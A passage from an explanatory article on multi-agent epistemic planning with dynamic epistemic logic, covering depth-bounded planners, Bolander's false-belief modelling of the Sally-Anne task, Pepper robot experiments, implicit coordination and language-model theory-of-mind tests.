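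The search starts with b equal to the modal depth of the goal and proceeds breadth-first. Contraction may discard information that matters later. If a state is guaranteed to be accurate only up to depth 3 and the next action has a precondition of depth 1, the resulting state is guaranteed to be accurate only up to depth 2. The planner therefore records this depth for each state, and lowers it only if contraction has lost information. It skips actions whose conditions are too deep to evaluate, and abandons a branch when it can no longer evaluate the goal there. If the search fails, the planner raises b by one and starts again.

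Every plan the planner returns is correct for the original, unrestricted task. If a plan with at most u actions exists, a search with b = cu + o will find one, where c is the greatest depth of any precondition or postcondition and o is the depth of the goal. For a plan of five actions with conditions of depth 1 and a goal of depth 2, b = 7 is enough. If all conditions concern plain facts, c is 0 and b only needs to equal the depth of the goal, which gives another proof that this class is decidable. In general, though, u is not known in advance. If there is no plan, the planner may keep raising b forever, as expected from the undecidability theorems.

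For a fixed b, a version of the search that drops repeated states runs in (b+1)-EXPTIME. The proof relies on counting the states that formulas up to depth b can distinguish. With p facts and a agents, there are at most 2ᵖ such states at depth 0, and if the limit at one depth is N, the limit at the next is 2^(p + aN). With two facts and two agents, the limit is 4 states at depth 0, 1,024 at depth 1, and 2²⁰⁵⁰, a number with 618 digits, at depth 2. A particular task may reach only a tiny fraction of these states. If b and the numbers of agents and facts are all fixed, which the three authors consider realistic for many applications, the running time grows only polynomially with the rest of the task.

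In tests on several standard benchmarks, a simpler version that does not check for repeated states was consistently faster than a breadth-first planner with ordinary contractions. In most cases both planners generated about the same number of states, so the simpler version was probably faster because its states were smaller.

The clearest figures come from a problem that the new planner's developers designed to show its strengths. An agent has to turn on several switches. A different agent supervises each switch, and no one else notices when it goes on. With eight switches, the new planner took 16 seconds and the other planner took 5 minutes. With nine, the new planner took 3 minutes, while the other had not finished after 30.

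This problem suits the method unusually well because the goal concerns only plain facts. Setting b = 0 is therefore enough, and every state shrinks to a single world, while the ordinary planner must track everyone's mistaken beliefs. Even so, adding one switch made the new planner about eleven times slower. Nine switches have only 512 on/off combinations, so the planner probably spent most of its time reaching the same combinations in different orders. Checking for repeated states should help a lot.

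In the published version, Bolander, Burigana and Montali (2025) introduce a planner called DAEDALUS and report that it outperforms an earlier epistemic planner, EFP 2.0, on several benchmarks. DAEDALUS looks for the plan that needs the least depth of reasoning, which may not be the shortest. In *Decidable Multi-agent Epistemic Planning*, Feng and Lakemeyer (2026) also limit how deeply agents reason about one another, but they use the situation calculus, a different logic of action. Their limit makes planning decidable, and their algorithm finds the shortest plan.

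### Turning beliefs into plain facts

Muise, Belle and colleagues also limited the nesting of beliefs in *Planning over Multi-Agent Epistemic States* (2015), but did not use possible worlds. Their method treats a statement such as "Anne believes that Bob believes p" as a single fact with no inner structure. It translates the task into these facts and gives it to a classical planner. Each action becomes one event with conditional effects, which change a fact only if some condition holds. For example, an announcement makes "Bob believes p" true if Bob is in the room.

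In this form, it is almost trivial to get two agents to believe p without either believing that the other does. The planner starts with B₀p, B₁p, B₀B₁p and B₁B₀p all false. One private announcement makes the first true, and another makes the second true, which achieves the goal. This method can therefore handle secrets, which separable actions cannot. Because there are finitely many facts, there are finitely many states, so the planner can always determine whether a plan exists.

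However, the designer has to fix the maximum depth of belief in advance, and the translation grows exponentially with that depth. With five agents, each plain fact produces 5 statements of the form "i believes p", 25 of the form "i believes that j believes p" and 125 at the next level, not counting negations. The method also records beliefs only about individual facts. In the number puzzle, Anne knows that Bill has 1 or 3 without knowing which, and the solution depends on this kind of knowledge. DEL represents it with two linked worlds, but a list of separate beliefs has no entry for it.

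Other translations have different limitations. Bolander and colleagues note that Kominis and Geffner (2015) avoid the exponential growth by allowing only public announcements, public changes of fact, and announcements to some agents while the others look on. All these actions are separable, so again nothing can happen unnoticed. Depth-bounded planning allows the full range of event models and raises the depth limit as needed, but it has to manipulate whole epistemic states and may never stop.

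### How large a problem can planners solve?

The depth-bounded planner took three minutes to solve the switch problem, although the solution has nine steps and a person would see it at once. The planner was slow partly because it searches breadth-first, without guidance towards the goal. Classical planners usually rely on heuristics, which estimate how far a state is from the goal so that the planner can try promising states first. Such estimates are harder to devise when a state is a network of possible worlds.

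*Scaling Multi-Agent Epistemic Planning through GNN-Derived Heuristics* (2025) uses machine learning to produce heuristics. A graph neural network, which takes a graph of nodes and links as input, guides a planner called deep, a modern reimplementation of EFP. The experiments compare this approach with breadth-first search on standard benchmarks, mainly by the number of states each planner expands (tries further actions from). This number measures how well the network guides the search, but not how much time it saves overall, because the network also has to evaluate states and each update can still be slow.

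Planners are also difficult to compare because their designers have tested them on different problems, sometimes including ones devised to favour a particular method. The International Epistemic Planning Competition, the first epistemic track of the field's main planning contest, was scheduled for the ICAPS conference in Dublin in summer 2026. One of its aims was to provide new benchmark problems for future research.

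## Can an artificial agent use this to reason about what others know?

The planners described so far start from an epistemic state that somebody has written down. A robot among people has to build that state itself by watching what they do and working out who noticed each action.

Bolander thinks that to reason about what others know, a robot needs a theory of mind, which is the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to them. In *Seeing is Believing* (2014), he argues that people need a theory of mind for social intelligence, so machines probably do too. This argument is weak on its own, because a machine might achieve social intelligence in some other way. Dissing and Bolander give a more practical reason in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2020). An office robot should tell an employee when the item they are looking for has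 been moved, but it becomes a nuisance if it keeps telling people what they already know. To tell these cases apart, it has to keep track of what each person believes.

### The Sally-Anne task

Psychologists often test children's theory of mind with a false-belief task, in which the child must say what someone with a mistaken belief thinks or will do. In the Sally-Anne task, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. Anne moves the marble to a box, and Sally comes back. The child must then say where Sally believes the marble is. The right answer is "in the basket", but children under four generally fail. Bolander proposes that a socially intelligent machine should at least pass such tests. He does not claim that his model resembles the way people solve them.

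Bolander and Andersen's 2011 framework uses S5, so it cannot represent Sally's false belief. In S5, she always considers the actual world possible, so she cannot rule out that the marble is in the box, where it really is. At most, she can be unsure whether it is in the box or the basket. If she were unsure, she might look in either place, but because she believes the marble is in the basket, she goes straight there.

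Without the S5 restriction, an event model can represent Anne's move the same way as the private announcements to agents 0 and 1. Anne knows that the marble is moving, while Sally thinks nothing is happening, so the model correctly gives Sally the false belief that the marble hasn't moved.

Bolander points out a flaw in this solution. If Sally never leaves the room, the same event model still gives her a false belief, even though she saw the marble move. Her absence is part of the action's description, when it should be part of the state. The designer also decides in advance what Sally would notice, which is the hard part of the test.

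His repair is to attach conditions to the links between events. The state now records who sees whom, and the rule for links becomes:

(w, e) R′ᵢ (v, f) exactly when w Rᵢ v and the condition on i's link from e to f is true at w

Every physical action can then have the same two events, e0 (it happens) and e1 (nothing happens). An agent's edge from e0 leads back to e0 if the agent is acting or can see who is acting. Otherwise, it leads only to e1. A second kind of action, such as leaving a room, changes who sees whom.

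| Step | Do Sally and Anne see each other afterwards? | Where the marble is | Where Sally believes it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sally puts the marble in the basket | Yes | Basket | Basket |
| Sally leaves | No | Basket | Basket |
| Anne moves the marble | No | Box | Basket |
| Sally returns | Yes | Box | Basket |

Before the third step there is a single world w, with the marble in the basket. The update pairs w with both events, which gives the actual world (w, e0), where the marble is in the box, and (w, e1), where it is still in the basket. Anne links (w, e0) to itself, but Sally cannot see Anne and so links it only to (w, e1). Sally's return changes only who sees whom, so her false belief remains. If she had stayed, she would have linked (w, e0) to itself and believed that the marble was in the box.

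The second-order chocolate task tests reasoning about what one person believes another person believes. John puts some chocolate in a drawer and leaves. He then watches through the window as Mary moves the chocolate to a box, but she doesn't notice him. The question is where Mary believes that John believes the chocolate is, and the answer is "in the drawer".

After John starts watching, there are two worlds. John sees Mary in the actual world but not in the only world Mary considers possible. When she moves the chocolate, the condition on John's link therefore gives different results in the two worlds. In the actual world he learns that the chocolate is in the box, but in the world Mary considers possible he notices nothing and still believes it is in the drawer.

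The action is no more complicated than Anne's. Bolander proves that an ordinary event model of it would need at least three events, and the links between them would already contain the answer to the test. In general, his two-event actions would need 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 events in an ordinary event model for n agents, or 513 for ten agents.

A person still has to translate "John peeks through the window" into "John starts seeing Mary". Bolander concedes that machines cannot yet do this entirely by themselves, but considers it much easier than designing each event model from scratch. His method also does not cover the many false-belief tasks in which somebody lies or discovers a mistake, because the product update cannot revise beliefs. He proposes using plausibility orderings for those tasks.

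A planner could use the same model to create false beliefs as well as to recognise them. In Bolander's example, Anne might plan to ask Sally to go outside so that Anne can move the marble while Sally is away.

### A robot that keeps track of beliefs

Dissing and Bolander put a version of this model on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Two people stand behind a table with three coloured cubes and three numbered boxes. One camera covers the table and another covers the people. Software recognises faces, body positions and printed markers on the cubes and boxes, and keeps a record of where everything is.

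Simple rules turn these positions into events. If a person's hand enters a small sphere around a cube, the person has picked it up. If a held cube disappears at the opening of a box, the person holding it has put it inside. Each event corresponds to a logical action, which the robot uses to update its epistemic state. When someone enters or leaves, the robot updates who sees whom, assuming that everyone in the room sees everyone else.

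The robot answers spoken questions by searching this state. To answer "Where does A believe that B believes the red cube is?", it searches for a box x such that B_A B_B In(red cube, x) is true.

In 25 experiments, 50 people unfamiliar with the robot played Sally and Anne. The robot identified their false beliefs correctly every time. In most experiments, however, it missed at least one action, usually because a participant moved a cube too fast for the camera, and the participants had to repeat the action. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence of how the robot would do in an office, where nobody would repeat an action for it. It also adds little evidence for the logic, which is bound to give the right answer if the robot has registered every action. Dissing and Bolander themselves say that only perception can make the robot fail.

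Dissing and Bolander also devised a new second-order task on paper and acted it out in front of the robot. The red cube starts in box 1, and A leaves the room. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back to box 1. A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. A and B now both believe, correctly, that the cube is in box 2, but each believes that the other thinks it is in box 1. The robot answered correctly without being programmed for this task. As far as Dissing and Bolander know, it was the first robot to pass a higher-order false-belief task. Earlier robots usually kept a separate list of beliefs for each person, and none of those they surveyed handled beliefs about other people's beliefs.

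The robot could also volunteer information. If somebody says they have come to pick up a cube, it checks whether they are wrong about where the cube is, and tells them only if they are. It also treats reaching for a box as a sign that the person wants something they believe is inside. If the cube is no longer there, the robot says where it is now.

These two rules and the kinds of action the robot could recognise were fixed in advance. The robot assumed that its own beliefs were always correct and that everybody noticed when someone started or stopped watching. The second assumption rules out John's secret peeking, so the robot as built could not have followed the chocolate task. Dissing and Bolander reply that this assumption is a simplification that the logic does not need. They also say that the system has no limit on the number of people, cubes, boxes or actions, and that it ran in real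 time in their scenarios. But Andersen and Bolander (2015), in *Towards Theory-of-Mind agents using Automated Planning and Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, had warned that an agent with limited resources cannot track every possibility, so it has to discard the unlikely ones and be able to revise its beliefs if it turns out to be wrong.

### Planning around what other people know

A robot that decides for itself when to speak and when to act has to plan, and its plans may depend on what other people do. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* (Engesser, Bolander and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Bob, who wants to borrow Anne's apartment while she is on vacation. Anne could leave the key under the doormat. Bob could then let himself in, but he does not know where the key is, so Anne cannot expect him to look there. She should also plan to call him to tell him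 where it is. She does not have to tell him to pick up the key and open the door, because he can work that out.

This is implicit coordination. The agents share a goal but do not agree on a plan in advance. Instead, each plans by taking the others' perspectives. A plan may include someone's action only if that person will know, when the time comes, that the action is possible and that the rest of the plan will work. Once the key is under the mat, the condition for Anne's plan is:

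K_Anne((call)) K_Bob((take)) Has(Bob, Key)

Here ((a))φ means that action a is applicable and that φ will be true after it. The formula means Anne knows that she can call Bob and that, after the call, he will know that he can take the key and that he will then have it. Each further step in a plan adds another K and another action.

A planner checks this condition by shifting perspective before each action. It adds to the designated worlds every world that the person about to act cannot tell apart from them. Without the call, shifting to Bob's perspective adds a world where there is no key under the mat. Bob's attempt to take the key would fail in that world, so the planner rejects the plan.

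In *DEL-based Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Bolander, Dissing and Herrmann (2021) built a planner on this idea and connected it to the robot Pepper. They wanted to avoid a robot that helps a woman look for her glasses and then announces, "I found your glasses! They are in your hands!"

At each state, the planner goes through every agent's actions. For each action, it shifts to the acting agent's perspective, checks that the action is applicable, applies the product update and contracts the result. One successful action is enough to solve a state, but every outcome the acting agent considers possible must lead to the goal. The search is breadth-first. If it succeeds, it gives each agent a policy that minimizes the worst-case number of steps.

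As in the later depth-bounded planner, contraction makes equivalent states identical, so the planner can quickly detect repeated states and no policy can treat equivalent states differently. It has to be common knowledge that the goal has been reached, because otherwise one agent might keep working after another has reached it.

Bolander and colleagues compared this planner with the 2017 planner on pathfinding problems in which two to four agents have to reach their destinations on a grid. Each cell can hold only one agent, and each agent knows only its own destination. The older planner was faster on small problems but failed to finish the three largest within 48 hours. On the largest problem that both solved, the new planner was 19 times faster.

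The contraction did not cause this improvement. No states merge in the pathfinding problem, and the new planner was even faster without contraction. Contraction does help in a second problem, where two agents take turns flipping a coin and each sees only their own results. It keeps every state at two worlds instead of letting the number of worlds double with each flip.

In one scenario, the robot Pepper and a person each look for a particular cube in four closed boxes, but each can reach only two. The planner, which treats speech as one action among others, has Pepper look in the boxes it can reach and speak up if it finds the person's cube, but say nothing about other cubes. *Theory of Mind and Epistemic Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bolander, 2021) describes a robot that can either hand a person a cube or say where it is. If speaking takes less effort than moving things, the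 best plan is to say where the cube is.

In the other scenario, the robot and a person find their way around a small grid on the floor without talking. Only one of them can move at a time, so lights on the robot show the person when to move. If the person does something unexpected, the robot makes a new plan.

Bolander and colleagues describe these scenarios and provide a video, but they report no success rates, no comparison with a robot that ignores others' perspectives, and no measure of how people found working with their robot. The scenarios show that the system can run on a real robot, but it would take controlled trials to show whether it makes robots better partners.

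This planner also returns to S5, which its designers list as a significant limitation. The 2021 robot can therefore plan what to say but cannot represent anyone as mistaken. The 2020 robot could represent false beliefs, but it spoke according to fixed rules. A robot would need both abilities to plan how to correct Sally's mistake.

### When correct plans collide

Agents can fail together even if each has a plan that is guaranteed to work, because their plans differ. *Better Eager Than Lazy?* (Bolander, Engesser and colleagues, 2018) studies how this happens. Suppose either of two agents could reach the goal with a single action. If both are lazy, meaning they prefer plans in which somebody else acts, each waits for the other and nothing happens.

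Eager agents, who prefer to act themselves, avoid this deadlock but can undo each other's work. Suppose a chess piece stands in the middle of a row of five cells, and the goal is to get it to either end. Agent 1 can only move it left, and agent 2 only right. Agent 1 moves it left, agent 2 moves it back, and they can repeat this forever.

The remedy is for agents to choose the shortest plan and to break ties by preferring to act themselves. After agent 1 has moved the piece one cell to the left, the left end is closer, so agent 2 lets agent 1 finish. The agents must also measure each route from the perspective of the agent who would take it. Otherwise, if agent 1 thinks that the piece may be in cell 3 or 4, while agent 2 thinks that it may be in cell 2 or 3, each calculates that the other has the shorter route, and both wait.

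Bolander and colleagues prove that such agents always succeed if a solution exists, if they plan for every contingency, and if they all have the same information. The last condition excludes most of the situations epistemic planning was designed for. Suppose both ends of the row are targets, but agent 1 knows only about the left end and agent 2 only about the right. The only plan agent 1 knows will work is to move left, and the only plan agent 2 knows will work is to move right, so the piece can again go back and forth forever. Being less eager would not help, since neither agent has another plan to choose. Any group of two or more agents can fail on some solvable task, however they choose among their plans.

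Communication can solve many of these problems. In a pathfinding example with two robots, success is guaranteed if the first to reach its destination can announce this, for instance by visibly powering down. The agents could also learn from each other's moves. If agent 1 moves the piece left, agent 2 could infer that there is a target there, because a sensible agent would not make that move otherwise. The 2018 model does not allow this inference, because its agents choose their actions from the current state alone and do not consider why the others acted as they did. In his talk *From Dynamic Epistemic Logic to Socially Intelligent Robots*, Bolander (2023) still listed "implicit coordination done right", with this kind of inference, as an open question.

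The guarantees also depend on every agent reasoning perfectly. A person may fail to see their part of a plan, even when the robot has correctly worked out that they know enough to find it. The 2021 robot can make a new plan when someone does something unexpected, but it keeps waiting if the plan relies on a person who never acts.

### Language models

Language models can answer questions about Sally and Anne without anyone writing event models for them. *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) tested eleven models on 40 false-belief tasks, counting a task as solved only if the model got all eight versions right. The June 2023 version of ChatGPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children, and models have since improved a great deal. In 2020, Dissing and Bolander called machine learning a very interesting alternative to their approach, but saw a crucial advantage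 in a system that provably passes every false-belief task within its range, as long as it perceives the actions correctly. In another 2023 talk, Bolander asked why one should not "just make ChatGPT or GPT-4 do it all", and granted that GPT-4 could do amazing things. His example, a picture of the logician Kurt Gödel that he had asked it to draw in code, did not test theory of mind. Researchers have since combined the two approaches. *DEL-ToM* (2025) uses DEL to improve language models' theory-of-mind reasoning as they answer, and *Beyond Memorization* (2026) uses puzzles about knowledge to test whether models reason or only recognise familiar patterns. DEL suits such tests because it can compute the correct answer to a puzzle no model has seen, provided that somebody has first described the puzzle's actions in logic.
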